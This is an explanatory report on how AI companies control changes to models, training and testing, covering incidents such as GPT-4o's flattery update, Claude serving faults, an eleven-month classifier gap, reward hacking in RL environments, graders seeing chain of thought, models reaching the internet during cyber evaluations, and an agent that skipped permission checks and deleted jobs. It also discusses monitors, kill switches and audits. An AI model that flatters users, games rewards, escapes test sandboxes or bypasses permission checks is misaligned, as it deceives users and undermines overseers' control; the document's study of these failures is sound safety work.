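An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.10 higher than a flattering one, and three changes each cut that lead by 0.04. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.06, and any two leave it ahead by 0.02. All three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02, so training starts to push the model towards flattery, which testing each change separately would not have revealed.

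OpenAI did test the combined model, but its A/B test partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to improve. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, the reward encourages flattery, and flattery then improves the test results. A measure not used in training would have been a better check.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The bad version was in use for about five days. The Sunday edit was itself an urgent change to a prompt that affected hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI doesn't say who reviewed it.

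OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to let some users try certain updates early. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to explain even small updates in future. But a later training reward led ChatGPT to talk about goblins, and no test failed.

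Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers. That is easier to say in hindsight, since testers may also feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI has not published figures on how often this happens. A company could measure it by recording each tester's verdict before launch and comparing it with what happened later.

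OpenAI describes its decision as a choice between launching and withholding the update. It could also have kept the new version in the A/B test for another week while staff worked out what felt wrong and found a way to measure it.

### Three faults outside Claude's weights

Users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers in early August 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the problems to three faults in the systems that serve the models. The faults were not in the weights, so comparing the weights' hash with the approved one would not have detected them.

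| What changed | What users got | When |
|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 18 September, when the fix reached the last platform |
| A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September |
| New code for choosing each word | Answers in which the likeliest word could go missing | Late August to at least 12 September |

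The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, and in the worst hour two days later, the fault affected 16% of requests. Someone reviewing the traffic change would probably have approved it, since it did harm only in combination with a fault nobody had found. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

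The third fault began when engineers fixed an earlier bug. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software picks from the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for TPUs sometimes dropped the most likely token, and engineers added a workaround. The token was dropped because two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could rank different tokens as most likely. In August 2025, engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed.

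The workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for quickly finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. If "Paris" has a 95% chance of being the next word and the software drops it, the model's output has to come from the words that share the remaining 5%. Engineers struggled to find the bug because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the shortcut, and even whether debugging tools were on.

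Anthropic had used benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and a canary release. Its tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Average scores also change little when a fault affects few requests. If a model answers 90% of test questions correctly and a routing fault lowers this to 70% for 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy falls by only 0.16 percentage points. To detect that drop reliably, the company would need to score more than half a million answers from each version.

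Counting the short requests that arrive at the long-request servers would be far easier. There should be none, so a single one would expose the fault. Knight Capital lacked a similar check on its order router. A company can check directly for many of the faults it anticipates, but it still needs quality checks for faults nobody has thought of.

Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after complaints became more frequent. Its privacy rules limit engineers' access to users' conversations, which protected users but made the faults harder to reproduce. Complaints also differed between platforms, so they didn't point to one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic says it lacked a clear way to match complaints to its recent changes. A single log of every change, including routine ones, would have given investigators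 a short list of changes to check for that day.

Anthropic corrected the routing and rolled back the other two changes. It replaced the shortcut with an exact method, accepting a small loss of efficiency, and added a test for unexpected characters. It also planned to test quality continuously on the live systems, where the routing fault had occurred, as well as before release.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

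In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against catastrophic misuse. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes these safeguards, which included offline monitoring, access controls, and classifiers that screened conversations in real time. But the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers.

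The gap lasted until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed it that August in its second Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 contractors had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and their screening often could not have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

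The cause was a flag intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of messages the classifiers would have flagged, so staff who checked the log would have seen no sign of trouble. Like the flag that Knight Capital reused, it had an effect its designers had not intended.

An audit of changes could easily have missed this, because the problem was the traffic that the new safeguards left out, and the safeguards themselves may have had a complete change record. An auditor therefore needs a list of every exemption from a safety control, showing who has it, who approved it and when it expires. An internal exemption that had grown to cover 50,000 outsiders should have stood out on that list.

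### What the transcripts could show

Anthropic still had transcripts of the conversations, so staff could later have a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, screen everything the people on these platforms had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of the conversations could have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes.

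This is reassuring, but the red-teaming transcripts deserved a more thorough review. Anthropic said that a red-teaming job would have given an attacker the access they needed, and someone in that job could ask dangerous questions without attracting attention. If 34 of the 378 transcripts had contained real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 1 in 20 chance of missing them all. A few people could have read the remaining 348 in days.

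The review also depended on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could estimate this with planted examples of misuse.

Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised the risk of an attack, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company believes that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. thezvi is less sure in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), because one good answer could be enough for someone stuck on a single step. Both views are plausible, and the transcripts aren't enough to tell which is right.

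The gap was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic published its first Risk Report and rated the relevant risk as very low. It had not considered the human-feedback platforms in that report. Anthropic has since raised the rating to low, and it now thinks similar gaps are more likely than it had believed. That likelihood may matter more than the result of the transcript review, because every safeguard in the report depends on someone having applied it everywhere. thezvi would now expect someone who defeats the classifiers to do so by finding traffic they don't cover, without needing a clever prompt.

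Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is explains how Anthropic found the gap. Anthropic did receive an outside tip about the same platforms in April. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off this access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had obtained model weights or customer data.

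The same Risk Report describes a smaller incident with a similar problem. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the agents from the deletions, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. New controls would very likely stop agents from skipping permission checks in the same way, but monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters.

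### Faults that nobody complains about

The four cases call for different controls.

| Case | What failed | How long it lasted | Control that might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok prompt edits | Someone bypassed review | About a day in May; unclear in February | Deployment software that rejects unapproved prompts |
| GPT-4o update | The company approved it by mistake | About five days | A test for flattery, or a longer trial after testers' warnings |
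| Claude serving faults | Nobody had tested how the changes interacted | Up to six weeks | Direct checks on live traffic |
| Classifier gap | The exemption left no record | Eleven months | A list of exemptions; regular test messages |

Two-person approval would probably have stopped only the Grok edits, and only if software had enforced the requirement. A second approver at OpenAI would have seen the same good test results as the first. At Anthropic, a second approver would have needed to know about a bug that nobody had found yet.

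The faults that annoyed people were found fastest. When users ask about baseball and get a reply about genocide, they post screenshots. Flattery took a few days to recognise, and slightly worse answers took weeks, because users couldn't easily tell a fault from an ordinary bad answer. Nobody had much reason to complain about a missing safety filter, since most contractors would never have noticed and anyone who wanted to misuse the model would have kept quiet.

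A company therefore has to look for missing safeguards itself. Every hour, it can send a harmless test message through every route into the model. The classifiers should always block this message, so the company can set an alarm to go off if the model answers. For the contractors' traffic, the first test would have failed within an hour.

The empty log could also have alerted someone to the problem. Sonnet 5's 1,197 flags over eleven months average about 25 a week. The live classifiers would have flagged a different number, but someone should have been suspicious when a route carrying around 400,000 exchanges a day produced no flags for weeks. Many alarms react only to an unusual rise, so companies also need alarms that react when the number of flags drops to zero.

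### Why candid companies look worse

Anthropic accounts for two of the four cases, largely because it published long descriptions of its failures, while xAI's statement about the May incident was a few short paragraphs. Suppose one company has ten serious failures and publishes eight, while another has forty and publishes two. Counting published failures would make the first company look worse, even though it had a quarter as many failures.

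Willison, in *Anthropic*, welcomed the detailed account of the 2025 serving faults but noted that the company's reputation for reliability had suffered. thezvi credits Anthropic for disclosing embarrassing failures it could have kept quiet, and had expected mistakes at least as bad. That credit is deserved only if the published failures are typical of the rest, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic left one incident out of the public report. Mythos 5, which the company had asked to review a draft, rated that incident among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models were aligned, and argued that the company could have published an account of it without the sensitive details.

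Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, though rivals may have checked without publishing the results.

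## How do AI companies control changes to training and testing?

A badly configured training or test system can do harm before a company releases the model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both found such faults and tightened the conditions for running a training job or a test. Most of the evidence for this comes from the companies' own posts, and outsiders have checked little of it.

### More environments than anyone could vet

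Adding an RL environment to a training run indirectly changes the model. Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to reward hack, and afterward began building tools to catch bad habits that models learn in training. The tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during each run.

In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back Mythos Preview and lost three days of training, partly because the model could earn a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding needless disclaimers. Anthropic changed the training environments before it resumed, because the model would probably have learned the same habits again in the old ones.

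By spring, staff were producing environments faster than reviewers could vet them. Software flagged the suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case. Suppose the software flags 60 environments a week and reviewers can judge 50. After ten weeks, 100 are waiting. If they stay in training while they wait, flagging them has no immediate effect. If they are taken out, researchers will press the reviewers to hurry. Anthropic does not say how long its queue was or whether flagged environments stayed in training.

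### Grading private reasoning by accident

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and monitors check it for signs of bad intent. If the program that scores the model during training also has access to this reasoning, the model can learn to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it is honest. Anthropic tries to keep the reasoning out of scoring, but found in 2026 that the scoring program had access to it in what the company called "a fraction of runs".

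The error affected about 8% of training episodes (attempts at a task), according to Anthropic's risk update for Mythos Preview, as reported in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of its training. Anthropic traced the leak it found in 2026 to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its environments, where it also found other problems caused by years of untidy code.

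Redwood, a research group that works on AI safety, thinks the larger error would have been easy to catch by reading 100 random examples of what the scoring program received. If 8% of episodes were affected, the chance that none of the 100 examples would be affected is about 1 in 4,000. For the smaller error, a sample of that size would have had only about a 1% chance of including an affected example.

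Software can look for the rarer errors. Redwood suggests taking a stored attempt, altering only the reasoning and scoring it again. If the score changes by more than it normally varies, the scoring program can see the reasoning. Redwood guesses that one person should have needed a few hours to notice the larger error and a couple of weeks to build a fairly reliable check, though it admits it is speculating about how Anthropic works internally. It notes that Anthropic's safety claims at the time did not rely heavily on the chain of thought, so the error weakened one check among several.

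Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. According to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI then scanned its past training runs with an automatic detector it had built and found that graders in some of them had also seen the reasoning. Both AI companies wanted to keep graders from seeing the reasoning, and neither noticed at the time that it had failed.

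### A month without changes

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the RL environments for its main models for roughly a month. Anthropic used this *change freeze* to repair a system that was not working well, whereas many companies use one to keep a working system stable before a busy season. Staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and wrote a specification that every reward and environment must meet. The people responsible for each environment tested and fixed it.

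During the freeze, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks. It required each one to be fixed and recertified before it could enter another training run.

| What Anthropic did | Equivalent in ordinary change management | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded three days of training and changed the environments | Reversal, then a fix of the cause | How it confirmed that the habits had not returned |
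| Had people judge the environments that software flagged | Testing and approval | How long flags waited |
| Wrote a specification for all environments | A set of approved settings, as in NIST's CM-6 | Who can change the specification |
| Stopped all changes for a month | Change freeze | Whether there were exceptions |
| Re-certified the fixed environments | Retesting and fresh approval | Whether someone other than the owner certified them |
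| Tightened the rules for dismissing a flag | Later review | How often reviewers still get it wrong |

The flagged environments were already in use, so the 10% figure gives some indication of how many flawed environments the old process had let through. It is a minimum, because Anthropic acknowledges that some escape detection. It includes both serious and trivial faults, and Anthropic gives no breakdown.

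Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags, which kept some flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic now plans to work more closely with the environments' owners to make its flags more accurate. The owners know the tasks best, but they also want their environments back in training, so they should not make the final decision on a flag.

To find out how much these faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated safety tests, this model did far worse than the company's released models. Training on many flawed environments can therefore do serious damage, but Anthropic tested only this concentrated case, not how much harm a small share of them does in an ordinary run. It says only that it suspects its quality control prevented worse incidents.

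### Tests that were online by mistake

Anthropic has also had to correct its test environments. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems through tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open.

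Anthropic and OpenAI were both initially unaware of their own incidents. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic began a review that covered 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything either.

The earliest known incident happened in January, about six months before anyone looked for such incidents. In July, Anthropic had dated the earliest incident to April, but it reported in September that its search had missed a set of transcripts containing the January incident, the fourth found. Staff came across these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR's outside review. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe.

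The environment was described in writing as "offline", but nobody verified that the machine was configured that way. Two companies were involved, so each could assume that the other had checked, as the crews at Minot did.

Reading transcripts is a poor substitute for that comparison. The July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, so someone who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. A small program inside the test environment could try to reach an outside address before the model starts. It would succeed whenever the connection was open, even if the run caused no harm. Anthropic lists validating every internet path among the measures that could have exposed the problem sooner.

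### What partners must now check

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run tests in an isolated environment with no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model itself, and someone should verify this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, have the model look for weaknesses in the environment and then try to get out, under close human supervision and with no internet connection.
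- Confirm that the task can be solved, since a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round it.
- State in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are allowed.
- Monitor the run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes outside those limits.

Anthropic also wants the limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the environment and makes the claim false.

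Anthropic resumed outside testing with these practices in place and follows them itself. It does not describe how it confirms that a partner has carried out the checks. The simplest evidence would be a log of each evaluation's connection test, written by the software that starts the evaluation.

A configuration check helps only when the internet connection is a mistake. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, so the environment would have passed the check. In such cases, testers have to rely on the prompt's limits and live monitoring. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the kind of behaviour seen in its own incidents, but new monitors that read transcripts afterwards would have missed one of the incidents.

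### OpenAI's conditions for running a job

After its July incident, OpenAI paused research jobs in which its leading models could run code or use tools that reach the internet. It then decided case by case which could resume. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. A model at that level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

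OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, sets out what each kind of work requires.

| Type of work | Condition |
|---|---|
| Any job that runs code written by a model | Stronger isolation from other systems |
| Jobs that involve Astra or cyber models, and other cyber work | The strictest security level |
| RL training and evaluations with tools, for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above | Live monitoring |
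| Any use of Astra with tools | Live monitoring |

When OpenAI published these rules, many Astra jobs were still paused because their environments did not meet the new standard. The company was moving safety research into compliant environments first.

The monitoring starts with detectors that examine the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects a concern. If a critical security boundary has probably been breached, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the job.

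A dangerous job could therefore run for an hour after the system first detected it, even if everyone met both limits. The rule is right that a job should stop when people are unsure. Its weak point is the word "expected", which leaves the pause to people who may be reluctant to interrupt an expensive run.

On 20 September, a mistake in the DNS settings left a training job with a way onto the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Detection was faster than the target, but the preventive control had failed a month after OpenAI announced stronger isolation.

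OpenAI also replayed the July incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the isolation failed and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what had happened in July.

### A safety case for each training run

OpenAI paused its frontier training after the September breach. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before "continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have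 long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to AI development, including training.

A safety case has to cover everything that keeps a run safe, whereas a change request covers one edit. For example, a safety case might claim that no model in the run can reach the internet. The evidence could include the network design, a connection test from that morning and the results of attempts to break out. A good case would also list what could undermine the claim, such as an edit to the DNS settings, so that anyone who made that edit had to reopen the case. A case based on the network design alone could have looked sound on 19 September.

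The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposed contents:

- manual and automated review of the training data
- graders that cannot see the model's reasoning
- limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested
- transcripts in write-once storage
- alerts that can pause a run automatically

The guidelines cover only RL training, not later use of a model inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

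Engineers who want a run to start will tend to write a persuasive case for it, so a safety case also needs a reviewer who looks for flaws in it. OpenAI has partly automated that review. While it paused training and internal use of its frontier models, it set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. In ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company says that such attacks are now part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can go ahead.

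OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, also describes an "offline world" in which models practise on saved copies of web pages, with no live connection. OpenAI reported that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This is a narrower claim than that they found no route. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems and had not verified the fixes.

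By November, OpenAI required a review of evidence at each stage. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. The company adds that its decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group, which doesn't commit it to consulting the group every time.

### Tying the safety case to an off switch

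On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central register of research jobs, to enforce its safety case requirement through software (OpenAI, *Control Room*). *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job that uses a model as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Control Room gives the job an ID, which must accompany every request for model output. The software that runs the model checks that the ID is still valid. A monitoring system or a researcher can stop a job by cancelling its ID, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds.

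OpenAI put the check where the model produces its output because researchers constantly rewrite the code for individual jobs, and an edit could remove a safeguard placed there. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused. This is the safer choice, but one fault can halt the company's research, which gives engineers a strong reason to want to bypass Control Room.

The 35 seconds start at the decision to stop. In September, the monitors took up to 15 minutes to raise the alert, and a person took another three minutes to start reading it. OpenAI is working to cut the 35 seconds to zero, but it would gain far more by shortening the time before the decision.

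CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent test results for the system and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. The number of safety cases OpenAI has rejected would be just as informative. If it has never rejected one, the requirement may have become a formality. It also matters whether editing a job's settings cancels its approval.

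### What the controls cost

These controls have slowed both companies. Besides the month-long freeze, Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks in the summer, and its product teams stopped work on most new features while staff moved to security. OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models for two weeks in August and frontier training for 11 days in September. It also put its largest planned RL run on hold, delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

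Monitoring continuously uses extra compute, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors (inference is the work of producing a model's output). If inference takes up half of a training run's compute and all of it is monitored, the run needs 10% more compute, so a 30-day run takes 33 days on the same machines. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*), so outsiders can't calculate how much compute monitoring uses overall.

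The benefit of these controls is harder to measure. Anthropic found faults in more than a tenth of its environments, and OpenAI caught one breach within minutes and repaired flaws that its own agents had discovered. Neither company has shown how many incidents its controls prevented. They could better estimate this by planting faulty environments and open connections, then publishing how many their checks caught.

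Even without such figures, small checks are clearly worth doing. Testing a connection before a run takes seconds, and if Redwood's guess is right, a couple of weeks' work could have kept graders from seeing Mythos Preview's reasoning. The month-long freeze fixed much more than that one error, but part of that month was needed because small checks had been put off.

The case for the most expensive measures is less clear. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, questioned whether physically separating data centres from the internet would add enough security to justify making research teams work at sites around the world. OpenAI's offline world avoids this requirement by relying on software and network barriers, which can be misconfigured.

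A company that slows down alone may also fall behind its rivals. On 30 November OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common industry standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Under these standards, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before their models passed agreed levels of capability. Anthropic has since said that it delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, and that the decision was independent of any safety incident.

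Common standards would protect a cautious company only if it could tell whether its rivals were following them. OpenAI proposes to measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, and has published results for its own models. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that these results come from OpenAI's internal code and that nobody outside the company can verify them.

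## What can outside auditors check, and what does the law require?

Anthropic and OpenAI's own publications are outsiders' only source on most of the controls the two companies adopted in 2026. Somebody has to check those accounts against the records, but people who are free to criticise a company usually see much less of its records than its own staff do.

### Four kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Who pays |
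|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Potentially everything, without data leaving the company | Reports to the board, but has the same employer as the people it audits | The company |
| Hired external auditor | Whatever the contract allows, usually for weeks or months | Works for another firm, but may want to be hired again | Usually the company |
| Embedded evaluator | Systems and decisions as they happen, for months or years | Works for another organisation, but may grow close to the staff | The company, unless a charity or shared fund does |
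| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Doesn't need the company's business, but may lack expertise | Taxpayers, or fees charged to the industry |

Banks and listed companies have long had internal auditors. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider how AI developers could use them. A chief audit executive would report to the board and could examine the models, the systems around them, and how the company makes decisions. Change control is mostly part of the surrounding systems, as are access rights and logging. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about these systems to go out of date more slowly than findings about models, and ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills needed.

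The company can staff the audit team itself, outsource it, or combine the two. In-house auditors see the most, but outsiders may view this as "marking one's own homework", and a former engineer may end up auditing a control she helped design. An outside firm looks more independent, but hiring one means sensitive information leaves the company. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping the chief audit executive in-house and bringing in specialists, who need not see the most sensitive material.

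Auditors have to read logs and incident records and talk to staff, because written procedures may not show what people actually do. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it left known flaws unpatched and attackers exploited them. Likewise, the paperwork for Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations described them as offline when they were not.

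Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year. If a company edits a system prompt every week, an auditor who inspects only the live prompt sees one of the year's 52 versions. She has to examine the record of changes to learn about the other 51.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in how much they can establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far to trust an audit's result.

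**AAL-1** provides limited assurance. The auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system. She can query several versions of the model and turn its safety classifiers on and off, but she relies heavily on the company's statements. She can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but she can't find out whether the company's practice matches its documents. For example, if the change policy requires two approvers, she has to rely on the company's statement that engineers follow it.

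**AAL-2, moderate assurance.** The auditor spends at least several months reading internal documents, interviewing staff, sampling training and testing logs, and repeating some of the company's tests. She also checks that the model she examined is the one the public uses, for instance by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' answers. This is the first level at which she could properly match releases to approvals. She can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but she assumes that her samples are typical and that nobody is deliberately deceiving her.

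At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, the lead auditor stays for years, can examine anything, and reviews major training runs and releases as they happen. Automatic monitoring checks for unannounced changes, and the certificate lapses when something important changes. Someone other than the company must fund the audit. A company could still defeat the audit by compromising the monitoring.

At **AAL-4 (very high assurance)**, several independently chosen teams assume that the company may be cheating. They use hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

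They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 for the leading developers. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have experience of auditing and stand to gain from more of it.

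For change control, the most useful warning from Brundage and colleagues is about *configuration drift*. An audit can describe a model correctly and still mislead people about the product if someone later relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. They recommend that each certificate state the model version and safety settings it covers, and lapse after a material change, but nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material. A certificate could at least include the hash of the approved combination of weights, prompt, classifiers and settings. A customer who can get the hash of the running version could then check whether the certificate still applies.

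### Auditing a year of changes

Suppose an auditor with AAL-2 access examines a year of changes at a company that runs a chatbot. She starts with the servers' request logs and finds that 412 different combinations of weights, prompt, classifiers and settings answered users during the year. The company has approvals for only 409 of them, so she has found three releases with no approval before drawing a sample.

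She then samples the other releases and finds the approval for each. It should be dated before the release and come from two people who were free to refuse. She also has the company's machines recalculate the hash of each stored file while she watches, since a hash copied from the change record would match the record even if someone had replaced the file.

Next she tests emergency access by having the on-call engineer use the emergency route on a spare server on a Sunday night, with one senior manager's permission. The alert should reach someone outside the team within minutes, and the access should end on time. On Monday, a reviewer who doesn't know about the test should ask the engineer to explain the access. If nobody asks, the company probably isn't doing the reviews that its policy requires after emergency access.

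Finally, the auditor plants a harmless unauthorised change. On a server that receives no public traffic, an assistant adds a space to the end of the system prompt without approval. This changes the prompt's hash, so the deployment program should reject the new prompt. If it doesn't, monitoring should report the mismatch, and the auditor times how long that takes. Before the test, she puts a hash of her written plan in the company's log so that she can prove the change was hers. Someone stands by to undo the change.

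An internal team could repeat the last two tests every month. An outside auditor could then check those results and run a few surprise tests.

### What 300 samples can show

If 1% of changes lack approval and an auditor checks 300 changes picked at random, the chance that all 300 were approved is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

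| Share of changes that lack approval | Random samples needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |

A quick way to get these numbers is to divide 3 by the share. They apply when the company makes far more changes than the auditor samples.

Checking 300 randomly sampled changes at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, which is feasible in an AAL-2 audit. If the auditor finds no violations, the violation rate is probably below 1%, but a company that makes 30,000 changes a year could still have made nearly 300 without approval. If a saboteur made just one of them, the sample would have a 1% chance of including it. Random sampling is therefore a good way to test whether staff usually follow the procedure, but it would probably miss a single act of sabotage, so the auditor still has to examine every high-consequence change.

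### What the laws say about changes

No law among those below requires an AI developer to keep a tamper-evident log of changes to its models.

| Rule | What bears on changes and logs | What it leaves out | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Event logs and procedures for managing modifications, for "high-risk" systems; risk assessment and cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models | Who must approve a change to a general-purpose model | General-purpose duties apply; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
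| EU Code of Practice | Someone must be responsible for assurance and report to the board | Who provides the assurance, and how | Voluntary; many developers have signed |
| California SB 53 | A published safety framework; reports on substantially modified models | Outside audits | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Annual outside audits | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
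| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus annual outside audits | National standards for those audits | Some duties start in 2027; audits start in 2028 |
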